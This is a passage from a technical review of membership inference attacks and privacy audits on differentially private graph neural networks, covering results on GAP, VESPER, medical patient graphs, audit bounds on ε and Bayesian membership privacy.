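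The main practical obstacle to using PrivGNN is that it needs a public graph. A hospital might find public data on patients, but perhaps not a contact network with matching features. Sajadmanesh and colleagues left PrivGNN out of their comparison for this reason, and Xiang and colleagues call it generally impractical because it needs so much public data.

### When the attacker can watch the training

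These node attacks on GAP, VESPER and CARIBOU all relied on the finished model's outputs. Xiang and colleagues tested a much stronger attacker, who sees every noisy gradient during training and can insert a canary, an artificial gradient designed to be easy to detect. The attacker then tries to tell whether training included the canary.

The attack's plotted accuracy was close to random guessing at ε = 2 and rose as the budget grew. The privacy guarantee alone explains much of the low accuracy at ε = 2. With Gaussian noise and even odds of membership, the best possible accuracy is Φ(μ/2), which is about 60% at ε = 2 and 93% at ε = 16, taking δ as 10⁻⁵. These limits are approximate because the tested method's trade-off curve isn't exactly Gaussian.

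This attack didn't level off at chance for every budget, as the black-box attack on GAP's GNNs nearly did. For an attacker who can watch the training, the choice between ε = 2 and ε = 16 does matter. Accuracy is easier to compare here because Xiang and colleagues measured it at the same four budgets. These are their results for a graph isomorphism network:

| Dataset (classes) | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
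|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (4) | 74.7% | 75.8% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Twitch (2) | 65.3% | 66.1% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| Amazon (10) | 76.9% | 80.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| PubMed (3) | 82.1% | 83.8% | 84.7% | 85.4% |
| Reddit (41) | 81.1% | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.6% |

Tightening the budget from ε = 16 to ε = 2 lowered model performance by about two percentage points on Facebook and seven on Amazon. If the revised privacy proof is right, the stricter budget lowers performance only slightly on most of these graphs, and an organisation would have little reason to choose the looser one.

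Xiang and colleagues ran the same attack on Daigavane and colleagues' method and found that it resisted about as well as their own. But the older method was much less accurate, classifying 32.7% of nodes correctly on Facebook at ε = 2, less than half as many as the new one. An attack on the gradients doesn't depend on how well the finished model works. Poor learning therefore can't explain the attack's low success here, though it might explain the result for the private GraphSAGE in the GAP experiment.

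### Patients, and the most exposed nodes

The average over all nodes may also hide how well an attack works on a few of them. *Privacy-Utility Trade-offs in Neural Networks for Medical Population Graphs* (2023) applies an attack by Carlini and colleagues to GNNs trained on patient data, and reports the true positive rate at low false positive rates. The attacker knows the model, the whole graph and the true labels.

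At ε = 5, the model resisted the attack even at a 1% false positive rate. At ε = 15 and ε = 20, the attack began to find members as the permitted false positive rate rose. The share of members it found at ε = 20 was close to the share for models without DP, which is much less reassuring about large budgets than GAP's AUC of 0.527 at ε = 16. But even against an unprotected GNN, the attack found only 0.9% to 2.3% of members, so a handful of patients could change the comparison.

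Clipping gradients also made the GNN less vulnerable to membership inference. Clipping alone gives no DP guarantee, so this part of the protection doesn't depend on ε.

Yıldırım and Khosla looked for the worst case among nodes. They added noise to the last layer of trained GNNs and used attacks to estimate a bound on the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. For a GCN trained on a random quarter of Cora and queried with all the edges, the noise lowered the median estimate from e^4.5, or about 90, to e^3.2, or about 25. When they chose the training nodes by snowball sampling, the median estimate was about e^11, or 60,000, with or without the noise. They didn't tie the noise to a DP budget, so these figures can't be compared directly with GAP's. The results suggest that how much the noise helps can depend heavily on how the training graph is chosen.

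## Why does the AUC reach chance at budgets that permit a strong attack on paper?

At ε = 8 and ε = 16, the attack on GAP and the two models compared with it had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, although a budget of 8 by itself allows an AUC of 0.9997. Part of this gap comes from summarizing the protection as a single pair of ε and δ, because Gaussian noise with the same budget allows an AUC of at most 0.88, or 0.98 at ε = 16. The rest, which is most of the gap, has several possible causes, some of which would give no protection against a better attack.

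### What the attacker doesn't know

The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has everyone's data except the target's, but the attacker that Sajadmanesh and colleagues tested had only a shadow graph and the finished model's posteriors.

The health office's noisy total of symptoms shows how much the extra knowledge helps an attacker. With a sensitivity of 10 and noise of σ = 10, an attacker who knows everyone else's answers can reach an AUC of 0.76 for a person with all ten symptoms. Suppose the attacker instead knows only the average for the other 100 people, whose individual counts have a standard deviation of 3. Their total then has a standard deviation of √100 × 3 = 30. Adding the office's noise gives a combined standard deviation of √(30² + 10²) = 31.6, and the best possible AUC falls to 0.59.

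The budget is the same in both cases. The additional protection comes from the attacker's ignorance, so it disappears if other people's data leak.

Xiang and colleagues' attacker saw every noisy gradient and got stronger results, which fits this explanation. However, the artificial gradients in that test were also unusually easy to detect, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the attacker's knowledge.

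### The noise has to cover the most influential node

DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide a node whose gradient reaches the clipping limit every time training uses it. Most nodes have less influence than that. In the toy model, the size of a gradient is the error in the predicted probability times the node's average. If the average is 4 and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.97, the gradient is 0.03 × 4 = 0.12. At a probability of 0.10, the gradient is 3.6, which clipping reduces to 1, the limit that Sajadmanesh and colleagues used.

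Suppose the two gradients stay at these sizes throughout training, and the noise gives ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The worst-case μ is 1.67, but the well-fitted node's own μ is about 0.2. The highest possible AUC is therefore 0.88 for the badly fitted node and about 0.56 for the well-fitted one.

An AUC over all nodes averages exposed and unexposed members together. If one member in twenty outscored a random non-member 88% of the time and the rest did so half the time, the overall AUC would be 0.52. The results for GAP are compatible with a small exposed group like this, but they don't show that one existed. Without DP, He and colleagues found that exposure varies with node degree.

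The attack on GAP also left part of the budget untested. The graph included the test nodes, and the attacker only had to find out which nodes belonged to the labelled training set. Noise in the aggregation step protects training and test nodes in the same way, so only the part of the budget that covers the encoder and the classifier limits this attack.

The MLP has no aggregation step, so its whole privacy budget goes to DP-SGD and its gradients need less noise for the same ε. If this explanation is right, the MLP should be easier to attack than GAP at equal budgets. On Facebook, the attack's AUC was 0.82 against both models without protection, but at ε = 16 it was 0.548 against the MLP and 0.527 against GAP.

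### Private training changes more than the noise

In private training, noise, clipping and fewer passes over the data can each narrow the generalisation gap and so weaken the attack. Clipping limits how much any node can influence the weights, and the private models in the GAP experiment made only ten passes instead of 100.

The number of passes is a misleading measure of how long the models trained. The unprotected models used the whole training set for each update, so 100 passes meant 100 updates. The private models used small batches and made more updates, about 770 on Facebook and 3,300 on Amazon, but each node contributed to only about ten of them. The private models therefore had fewer chances to memorise a particular node.

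These differences may not have affected the attack results. Sajadmanesh and colleagues list the unprotected AUCs under the names of the private methods, so the unprotected models may have used the private methods' settings. If so, the noise accounts for more of the drop.

Shorter training can't explain VESPER's results. Wu and colleagues trained every model, private or not, for five passes on the product and Reddit graphs and two on the payment network, and the attack's AUC still fell sharply as the privacy budget shrank.

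### A test on medical data

*Privacy-Utility Trade-offs in Neural Networks for Medical Population Graphs* includes a model without noise that is otherwise similar to the private ones, and compares the attack's results with the limits the privacy budget sets.

In a population graph, each node is a patient and the edges join patients with similar data. The researchers used three medical datasets. TADPOLE comes from research on Alzheimer's disease and has 1,277 patients. The second dataset covers 65 hospital patients with COVID-19, and the task was to predict who would need intensive care. ABIDE is a brain-imaging dataset on autism with 871 people. The researchers joined each person to the k most similar others, and tried both k = 5 and k = 30 for ABIDE.

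They trained GCNs with Daigavane and colleagues' node-level method, in the transductive setting. These are the average test accuracies over five runs:

| Dataset | No DP | Sampling and clipping, no noise | ε = 20 | ε = 15 | ε = 10 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TADPOLE | 72.7% | 76.1% | 72.4% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 69.5% |
| COVID-19 | 72.3% | 73.9% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 56.9% |
| ABIDE, k = 5 | 58.9% | 65.1% | 57.8% | 55.5% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
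| ABIDE, k = 30 | 68.5% | 65.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 51.9% | 51.4% |

On TADPOLE, even ε = 5 lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points, so poor model accuracy can't explain a failed attack there. On ABIDE, which has two classes, the private models with k = 30 did little better than random guessing, because more neighbours per person meant more noise.

The researchers attacked only the TADPOLE models, using LiRA with 128 shadow models. Their attacker had the whole graph and the true labels, and so knew far more than the one in the GAP experiment. The table shows the share of members the attack found at three false positive rates. The last column gives the upper limit on that share at a 1% false positive rate if the protection were equivalent to a single Gaussian release with the same ε and δ.

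| Model | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | Gaussian limit at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no DP | 1.15% | 1.38% | 1.84% | – |
| GCN, no DP | 0.92% | 0.92% | 2.30% | – |
| GCN, sampling and clipping, no noise | 0.23% | 0.69% | 2.07% | – |
| GCN, ε = 20 | 0% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 92% |
| GCN, ε = 15 | 0% | 0.46% | 0.69% | 76% |
| GCN, ε = 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.23% | 46% |
| GCN, ε = 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

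The researchers' own limits, calculated from ε and δ alone, are looser. For budgets of 10 or more, these limits allow an attack to find practically every member at all three false positive rates. At ε = 5 they are 15%, 74% and 99%. Much of the apparent gap at ε = 5 therefore depends on how the limit is calculated, but even 15% is far above the measured zero.

The differences between models are hard to interpret because the counts are small. All the true positive rates are multiples of about 0.23%, which suggests that the test had about 435 members. If so, at a 1% false positive rate, the attack found ten members without DP, ten at ε = 20, three at ε = 15, one at ε = 10 and none at ε = 5. Random guessing would find about four. With fewer than 1,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% allows no false positives.

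The attack found no more members when no noise was added, so the gap between 2.3% and the 92% limit at ε = 20 does not measure how well the noise worked.

The evidence that clipping alone made the GCN less vulnerable is weak, although Carlini and colleagues found the same effect in image models. The model without noise seems to combine clipping with neighbour sampling, so the attack results can't separate their effects. The attack found three fewer members against this model than against the ordinary GCN at the lowest false positive rate, and one fewer at each of the other rates.

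A separate experiment on synthetic graphs isolates clipping, though it measures accuracy rather than attack success. On a graph where 60% of neighbours shared a label, the unprotected GCN classified 73.6% of test nodes correctly. Clipping alone raised this to 91.0%, evidently by reducing overfitting, and sampling alone raised it to 83.1%, while DP with ε = 20 lowered it to 57.7%. Where only half of the neighbours shared a label, clipping lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 53.6%, and the researchers infer that the unprotected model had relied on memorisation. Reducing overfitting and memorisation would tend to weaken an attack, even without a privacy guarantee.

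### Why an edge-level budget can't explain a low node AUC

VESPER's privacy budget limits what the institution with the labels can learn about individual transactions from the noisy vectors it receives during training. The attack, however, simulates an outsider who queries the finished model to find out which people were in the training graph.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless take the low AUC as evidence that edge-level DP "might be adequate for reasonable privacy protection". Sajadmanesh and colleagues, by contrast, consider edge-level DP suitable only if the nodes' features and labels are public or not sensitive. They write that it "fails to provide appropriate privacy protection" when that information is private, as with user profiles in a social network.

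The unprotected MLP in the GAP experiment has an edge-level ε of 0 and a high attack AUC, so the edge-level guarantee can't produce the low AUC. Even a perfect attack is possible at ε = 0. If an organisation published the features and label of everyone in its training graph but left out the edges, it would satisfy edge-level DP at ε = 0, and anyone could use the list to check whether a person was in the graph.

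VESPER's noise also blurs the nodes' own features, but a rough estimate from Wu and colleagues' node-level theorem suggests that this guarantees little protection. They limited nodes on the public graphs to 20 or 50 neighbours. With a limit of 20, removing a node can shift a layer's output by 7.3, compared with 1.4 for an edge. If sampling protected nodes as much as it protects edges, noise that gives an edge-level ε of 4 would then allow a node attack with an AUC of about 0.995.

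Even this limit may be too low, because the theorem underestimates how much a removed node's own sum can change. The theorem also doesn't cover the labels. The institution that holds them trains the final part of the model without adding noise to them. Wu and colleagues suggest randomised response for the labels as an extension when the other institution might try to infer them.

### The same score without a privacy budget

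Some defences bring the AUC to 0.5 without providing any privacy guarantee or retraining the model. Olatunji and colleagues tested one that changes only the queries. Before the model answers, the server keeps at most three of the queried node's direct neighbours, chosen at random, and deletes the rest.

They compared it with two ways of adding noise to the posterior. The simpler one adds separate random noise to each class probability. The other shuffles the probabilities into a few groups and adds the same noise to every probability in a group. The table shows the attack's AUC against a GCN at settings that changed none of the predicted labels:

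| Dataset | Noise for each class | Noise for each group | Neighbours removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.813 | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| CiteSeer | 0.880 | 0.846 | 0.795 |
| PubMed | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.568 |
| Flickr | 0.820 | 0.745 | 0.500 |
| Reddit | 0.830 | 0.814 | 0.500 |

Removing neighbours worked best on Flickr and Reddit, where nodes have many edges. Olatunji and colleagues had found that the attack tends to classify neighbours alike, and they designed the defence to disrupt that pattern.

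The two AUCs of 0.500 probably arose because the attack model failed. Its recall was also exactly 0.500 on both graphs, while its precision was only 0.302 on Flickr and 0.176 on Reddit. An attack that gives every node the same answer produces this pattern if the evaluator averages each measure over members and non-members. The target model's weights had not changed, so they still held anything it had memorised.

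An attacker who knows about the defence could train the attack model on queries with the same neighbours missing, but Olatunji and colleagues don't report testing this. If the server removes every neighbour, each query becomes the 0-hop query that He and colleagues found more revealing on Cora and CiteSeer. It is less clear whether an adapted attack would succeed on Flickr or Reddit, since a 0-hop attack by Lassila and colleagues scored only 0.50 on Flickr.

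The two defences that He and colleagues tested, adding random edges and returning only labels, also lowered the attack's accuracy without any guarantee, and the tests had a similar weakness. When they added edges to the training graph, the attacker's shadow model still used a graph without the added edges. Their label-only test used one label from each of two queries. A later attack by Conti and colleagues got past that defence by using many queries per node.

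Conti and colleagues also tested whether ordinary measures against overfitting would stop their attack. The measures were batch normalisation, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), a strong penalty on large weights, and jumping knowledge, which passes every layer's output to the last layer. They tried all 15 combinations of these on an overfitted GCN trained on Cora_ML. The attack's accuracy was 0.596 without any of the measures, and it rose with nine of the combinations and fell with six.

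Conti and colleagues conclude that none of the four measures fully prevents the attack. Using all of them except batch normalisation lowered the attack's accuracy to 0.497, but adding batch normalisation raised it to 0.613. The weight penalty may explain this, because a strong penalty can shrink the weights until the model learns very little, and batch normalisation partly cancels the shrinking. They don't give the defended models' classification accuracy, so the 0.497 could come from a model that was no longer useful.

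Their less overfitted GCN for PubMed is a clearer example of a useful model with a low AUC. It had no DP and classified 86.7% of test nodes correctly. Four attacks that used its posteriors had AUCs between 0.508 and 0.516, but the label-only attack, which also used the true labels, reached 0.657. The failure of the first four attacks did not rule out that score, whereas a sound node-level budget of ε = 1 with Gaussian noise would have ruled it out.

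## Could a stronger test find leakage behind an AUC near 0.5?

A stronger test has already found leakage in GNNs without privacy protection. On Flickr, the older attack had an AUC of 0.50, while G-BASE had an AUC of 0.60 against the same models. When a model has a stated privacy budget, a privacy audit can also check for leakage. It calculates the smallest ε consistent with an attack's error rates and compares it with the stated ε.

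### From error rates to a lower bound

Under differential privacy, every attack must satisfy TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranging this gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an attack finds 2% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, and δ is negligible. Then ε must be at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so a stated budget of 0.5 would be false. A stated budget of 1 would be consistent with this result, but an audit can't confirm it, because a better attack might give a higher bound.

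These rates are only estimates, so auditors replace the TPR with a lower confidence limit and the FPR with an upper one. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) uses exact limits, known as Clopper–Pearson limits, and divides the permitted error probability between them so that both hold at once. At 95% confidence, an attack with a measured TPR of 2% and FPR of 1% gives these bounds:

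| Trials with members | Trials with non-members | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.59 |

With 1,000 trials of each kind, the attack has 20 correct accusations and 10 false ones, which isn't enough to show any leakage.

Ideally, each trial is a separate training run, with or without the target node. Scoring many nodes against one model takes much less compute, but the calculation then relies on their scores being independent and on members and non-members being interchangeable.

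### What it takes to refute ε = 8

Refuting a stated ε of 8 with this formula requires a TPR almost 3,000 times the FPR, because e^8 is about 2,981. An attack that finds 2% of members would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 149,000 non-members.

Demonstrating such a low FPR takes many trials. If an attack produces no false positives in n non-member trials, the upper confidence limit on its FPR is still about 3.7/n. Even a perfect attack would need about 11,000 member and 11,000 non-member trials to refute ε = 8. With 1,000 of each, it could show only that ε is at least 5.6. The attack that finds 2% of members would need about 550,000 non-member trials with no false positives to refute ε = 8.

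An ordinary AUC test is much less sensitive. With δ = 0, the AUC ceiling implies that ε ≥ ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)). The attack on GAP on Facebook, at a stated ε of 16, had an AUC of 0.527, which shows only that ε is at least 0.11. Without protection, the attack's AUC was 0.817, which gives a lower bound of 1.5, although the unprotected model has no finite ε. This AUC would therefore not have exposed a false claim that the unprotected model had an ε of 2.

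A serious privacy violation can also occur when the AUC is near 0.5. The attack described earlier identifies 1% of members with certainty and has an AUC of 0.505. It would disprove any guarantee with a finite budget and a δ below 0.01, because its true FPR at the top of the ranking is zero.

The test becomes easier if the stated guarantee is a full Gaussian curve instead of one pair of ε and δ. Under the curve for ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, an attack can find at most about 26% of members at a 1% FPR. An auditor who found clearly more would refute the guarantee with a ratio of true positive rate to FPR of about 26, instead of about 3,000.

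### What audits have found

Xiang and colleagues audited both their own training method and that of Daigavane and colleagues. They gave the auditor access to every noisy gradient, as in their attack with canaries. The audit of their own method worked as follows:

1. At each training step, add a canary to one of the gradients with a small probability. The canary is zero in every coordinate except the first.
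2. Add the usual privacy noise to the sum of gradients.
3. Measure how strongly the noisy sum points in the canary's direction, then subtract the canary and measure again.
4. Try various thresholds for separating the two sets of measurements, and keep the one that gives the strongest result.

The audited ε never exceeded the stated ε. The two were close at a stated ε of 2, and the gap widened as the stated ε grew. Xiang and colleagues found no violation in the older method either, and concluded that neither method's privacy accounting had bugs.

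That conclusion is too strong. When Xiang and colleagues audited their own method, they drew the size of each canary from the distribution in their privacy theorem, which describes how far one node can shift the sum of gradients. The audit therefore tests whether the noise hides shifts of those sizes, but not whether a real node could cause larger ones. It could miss an error in the assumed shifts, and the bug they acknowledged in their earlier privacy analysis shows that such proofs can go wrong.

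A more direct audit would add an actual node with unusual features and many edges, train many models with and without it, and try to tell the two groups of models apart. D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026), in *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*, used a similar approach to audit a published method for releasing a whole graph under node-level DP. They ran the method on pairs of graphs built to expose a violation and obtained lower bounds on ε above the stated value. This refutes the guarantee for the implementation they audited, though the error could be in the code rather than in the method's proof.

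D'Silva and colleagues audited a method that doesn't train a GNN, so their result doesn't directly apply to GAP or HeterPoisson, but it shows that a published node-level privacy budget can fail in practice. They also found that detecting the violation could depend on which statistic of the released graph they examined. An auditor who tries one statistic or one attack and finds nothing may have chosen a poor one.

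### Comparing models trained with and without a node

The attack on GAP applied one attack model to every node. LiRA, BASE and G-BASE calibrate to each node by comparing the target model's output with other models' outputs for that node.

Yıldırım and Khosla do this for GNNs with 1,000 shadow models, each trained on a new sample of the graph. They treat each model in turn as the target, and test a node v in four steps:

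1. Sort the other 999 models into those that trained on v and those that didn't.
2. For each model, compute the log-odds of v's true class, ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal distribution to the log-odds from the models that trained on v, and another to the rest.
4. Compare how probable the target's log-odds are under the two distributions, and multiply this ratio by the prior odds that v was selected. If the result exceeds 1, call v a member.

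Suppose the log-odds for one node average 2 in models that trained on it and 1 in models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The target model gives 1.8, which is 3.3 times as probable under the first distribution as under the second. If the node had a 25% chance of being selected for training, the prior odds are 1 to 3, so the posterior odds are 1.1 and the attack classifies it as a member. With a 10% chance, the posterior odds are 0.37 and the attack classifies it as a non-member, even though the model's output is the same.

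LiRA works similarly but usually leaves out the prior, and it depends on the log-odds being roughly normal. Lassila and colleagues suggest that this is why using 128 shadow models improved it so much on Cora and CiteSeer but only modestly on PubMed and Flickr. With few shadow models, LiRA also had a comparatively good AUC on the two small graphs, but BASE and G-BASE did better at low false positive rates.

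Another calibrated attack, RMIA, compares a model trained on the target node with one trained on a random other node in its place. Lassila and colleagues proved that BASE ranks nodes in the same order as one version of RMIA. BASE takes much less computation because it queries the models only about the target node, while RMIA also needs their outputs for many other nodes.

Full calibration takes a lot of computation on a graph because the right comparison depends on which neighbours were also members. To test 1,000 nodes, with eight possible sets of members for each node and eight shadow models for each set, an attacker would have to train 64,000 models. G-BASE uses the same eight shadow models for every node and set, which makes the attack practical but the calibration less exact. A stronger attack may therefore be possible.

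Lassila and colleagues attacked only ordinary GNNs, so their results don't show how much G-BASE would gain against GAP. The LiRA attack on the medical GNNs was calibrated, but that test had too few patients to settle the question.

### When the graph gives membership away

An audit can also report a violation where there is none. The usual calculation assumes that members and non-members are exchangeable, meaning that swapping one for the other gives an equally probable arrangement, so only training can reveal membership.

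Khosla proved that this can fail in the inductive setting, because after swapping a member with a non-member, the neighbourhoods no longer fit the training graph.

In the toy graph, A, B and C are members, and the records of B and C each list A as a neighbour. If we swap A with D, the members are B, C and D, but the records of B and C still list A, who is now outside the training graph. No sample could have produced this arrangement, because a training graph made of B, C and D has no edges. The original arrangement has a positive probability, so the two can't be equally probable.

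This can invalidate an audit even when the sampling is random. Suppose each node has a 10% chance of being selected as a member, and the attacker sees the edges among members and the edges among non-members, but none between the groups. A member with four edges in the full graph loses them all if none of its neighbours were selected, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66%. A non-member with four edges loses them all only if every neighbour was selected, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.

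An attacker who calls such a node a member whenever it has no edges therefore has a TPR of 66% and an FPR of 0.01%. The attacker never looks at the model, so these rates would be the same even if the model were pure noise. Yet the audit formula gives ε ≥ 8.8 for them, which would seem to refute a privacy budget of 8.

Khosla therefore doesn't convert the membership advantages in the edge-access experiments into bounds on ε, and warns that DP "may not be auditable" with practical node-level attacks. Exchangeability does hold in the transductive setting if the labelled training nodes are a random sample, because the graph stays the same whichever nodes are chosen. It therefore holds for the attack on GAP if the training nodes were chosen at random. Snowball sampling breaks exchangeability even in the transductive setting, because a node's chance of selection depends on which nodes were selected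 before it.

However, the theorem doesn't rule out every audit of an inductive GNN. An auditor can select the training nodes uniformly at random and always query with the same edges, such as those of the full graph. The queries then don't depend on which nodes were selected, so the swapping argument behind the AUC ceiling applies again if the budget covers replacing one node with another. The auditor can also avoid the problem by comparing runs with and without one fixed node while keeping the rest of the training graph unchanged.

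### When members resemble one another

One person's membership can also depend on other people's. Suppose a health study recruits households of five, in which either everyone takes part or nobody does. The study trains its model with Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which limits the AUC of an attack on one person to 0.58. But an attacker can look for the combined effect of all five people, which may be five times as large. This raises the AUC limit to 0.83 for detecting the household, which would reveal whether each member took part.

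The training still satisfies DP with ε = 1. In experiments with real data, Humphries and colleagues found that dependencies in the training set can greatly increase the success of ordinary attacks. An attack that beats the usual limit therefore doesn't prove that the privacy guarantee is broken unless the auditor has ruled out such dependencies. They are likely in graphs, where friends may join a study together.

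### Splits by sales rank and by date

Some standard benchmarks separate training and test nodes by a rule instead of at random. The standard split of ogbn-products, a graph linking Amazon products that customers bought together, puts the best-selling 8% in the training set, the next 2% in the validation set and the rest in the test set. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec split their Reddit graph by date, using posts from the first 20 days of a month for training and later posts for validation and testing.

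An evaluator who treats the training nodes as members and the test nodes as non-members is comparing two groups that differed before training. Best-selling products probably have more edges than obscure ones, since customers buy them alongside more products. Later Reddit posts may be about events that nobody mentioned in the first 20 days. These differences alone can make a model more confident about one group.

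The effect on the AUC can go either way. Suppose training raises members' scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, which on its own would give an AUC of 0.57:

| Members' scores before training, relative to non-members | AUC after training |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.57 |
| A quarter of a standard deviation higher | 0.64 |
| A quarter of a standard deviation lower | 0.50 |
| Half a standard deviation lower | 0.43 |

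In the third row, the model leaked, but an evaluator would see an AUC of 0.50 and conclude that the attack had failed. An attacker who knew that members' scores started lower could correct for the difference and recover the AUC of 0.57.

DP makes the comparison harder to interpret, because noise reduces the effect of training but doesn't remove the original difference between the groups. As the privacy budget shrinks, the AUC in the second row would fall from 0.64 towards 0.57 instead of 0.5, as long as the model still classified well enough to be more confident about one group. An evaluator could mistake the remaining 0.07 above 0.5 for leakage that the noise didn't prevent.

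This problem doesn't affect every experiment on such graphs. Xiang and colleagues split all their graphs at random and trained on 80% of the nodes. Sajadmanesh and colleagues trained on about 1.3 million of nearly 1.8 million Amazon products, so they can't have used a split that trains on only 8%. VESPER's test graphs also included purchased products and Reddit posts, and its attack results could have this problem if the members and non-members came from the standard splits.

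A simple check is to run the same attack on a model trained on neither the members nor the non-members. Any AUC clearly different from 0.5 must then come from the split. Calibrated attacks are less affected by the split because they compare each node with itself under different models. The safest remedy is to ignore the standard split and choose the members at random.

### Measuring what the attacker ends up believing

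In the framework that Yıldırım and Khosla call Bayesian membership privacy (BMP), the sampling of the graph is part of what has to be private. They define privacy by how certain an attacker can become. A procedure satisfies (ε_L, ε_R)-BMP if, for every node and every possible output,

e^(−ε_L) ≤ P(member | output) / P(non-member | output) ≤ e^(ε_R)

The right-hand limit restricts how sure the attacker can become that someone was a member, and the left-hand limit restricts how sure the attacker can become that someone was not. The two limits are separate because the harm may differ. In a training graph of patients, membership is the sensitive fact, while in a graph of employees considered for promotion, it is non-membership.

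Because these odds include the prior odds, the attacker's final certainty depends heavily on how the nodes were selected, even if training keeps the likelihood ratio at or below e:

| Chance of selection | Odds before | Highest odds after | Highest probability of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.91 | 48% |
| 80% | 4 | 10.9 | 92% |

Selection alone sets a minimum for ε_R. If someone has an 80% chance of being selected, ε_R must be at least ln 4, or about 1.39, even if the released model is pure noise. Under DP, such a model would have an ε of 0.

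The likelihood ratio in this definition also differs from DP's, which holds every other node's membership fixed and changes one node. Yıldırım and Khosla average over the other nodes' memberships, given that the node was or wasn't selected, so their ratio includes what the model reveals through the node's friends. They describe the DP-style version as strictly stronger because it must hold for every arrangement of the other nodes. This is true when memberships are independent, but not always. In the household example, every individual could have a DP-style ε of 1 (with δ = 0) while the averaged ratio reached e⁵.

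They also proved that BMP, like DP, is equivalent to a pair of limits on an attack's error rates, but BMP's limits depend on each node's chance of selection. They can therefore estimate ε_R from the errors of their calibrated attack. They tested GCNs and GATs on Cora and CiteSeer, with a quarter or half of the nodes in the training graph.

The table shows the median estimates for GCNs queried with all the edges, using the attack that includes the prior odds. The last column is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, which excludes the prior odds.

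| Dataset | Share of nodes used for training | Sampling | ε_R | Log of likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25% | Random | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Cora | 25% | Snowball | 6.1 | 11 |
| Cora | 50% | Random | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Cora | 50% | Snowball | 8.0 | 12 |
| CiteSeer | 25% | Random | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| CiteSeer | 25% | Snowball | 7.7 | 13 |
| CiteSeer | 50% | Random | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| CiteSeer | 50% | Snowball | 10 | 13 |

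An ε_R of 8 would mean that for some node and some output, the attacker could put the odds of membership at about 3,000 to 1. Snowball sampling raised the likelihood ratio in every pair of rows, but ε_R rose much less and fell in one pair. The smaller rise fits Yıldırım and Khosla's observation that the most exposed nodes tended to have a low chance of selection. Across all their experiments, the results depended most on the share of nodes used for training and whether noise was added to the model's last layer.

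The individual numbers are less reliable than this pattern. When a quarter of the nodes are selected at random, the prior odds are about 1 to 3, so ε_R should be about 1.1 lower than the log of the likelihood ratio. In the first row, ε_R is 0.9 higher instead, and its uncertainty range of 4.2 to 8.2 lies entirely above the expected value of 3.4.

The largest estimates are also too high to be supported just by counting an attack's mistakes across 1,000 models. If a node was in 250 training graphs and absent from 750, even a perfect attack would directly support a likelihood ratio of only about 200, or e^5.3. Estimates of e^11 to e^13 must therefore depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions, in particular that an attack's error rates are equally likely to fall anywhere within the permitted limits.

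Yıldırım and Khosla tested only two small citation graphs, and they assume an attacker who knows the whole graph, every label and the sampling procedure. They leave designing training methods with a provable BMP guarantee to future work. Because they didn't tie their noise to a privacy budget, their experiments don't show what ε_R a GNN trained at a node-level ε of 1 or 8 would have.
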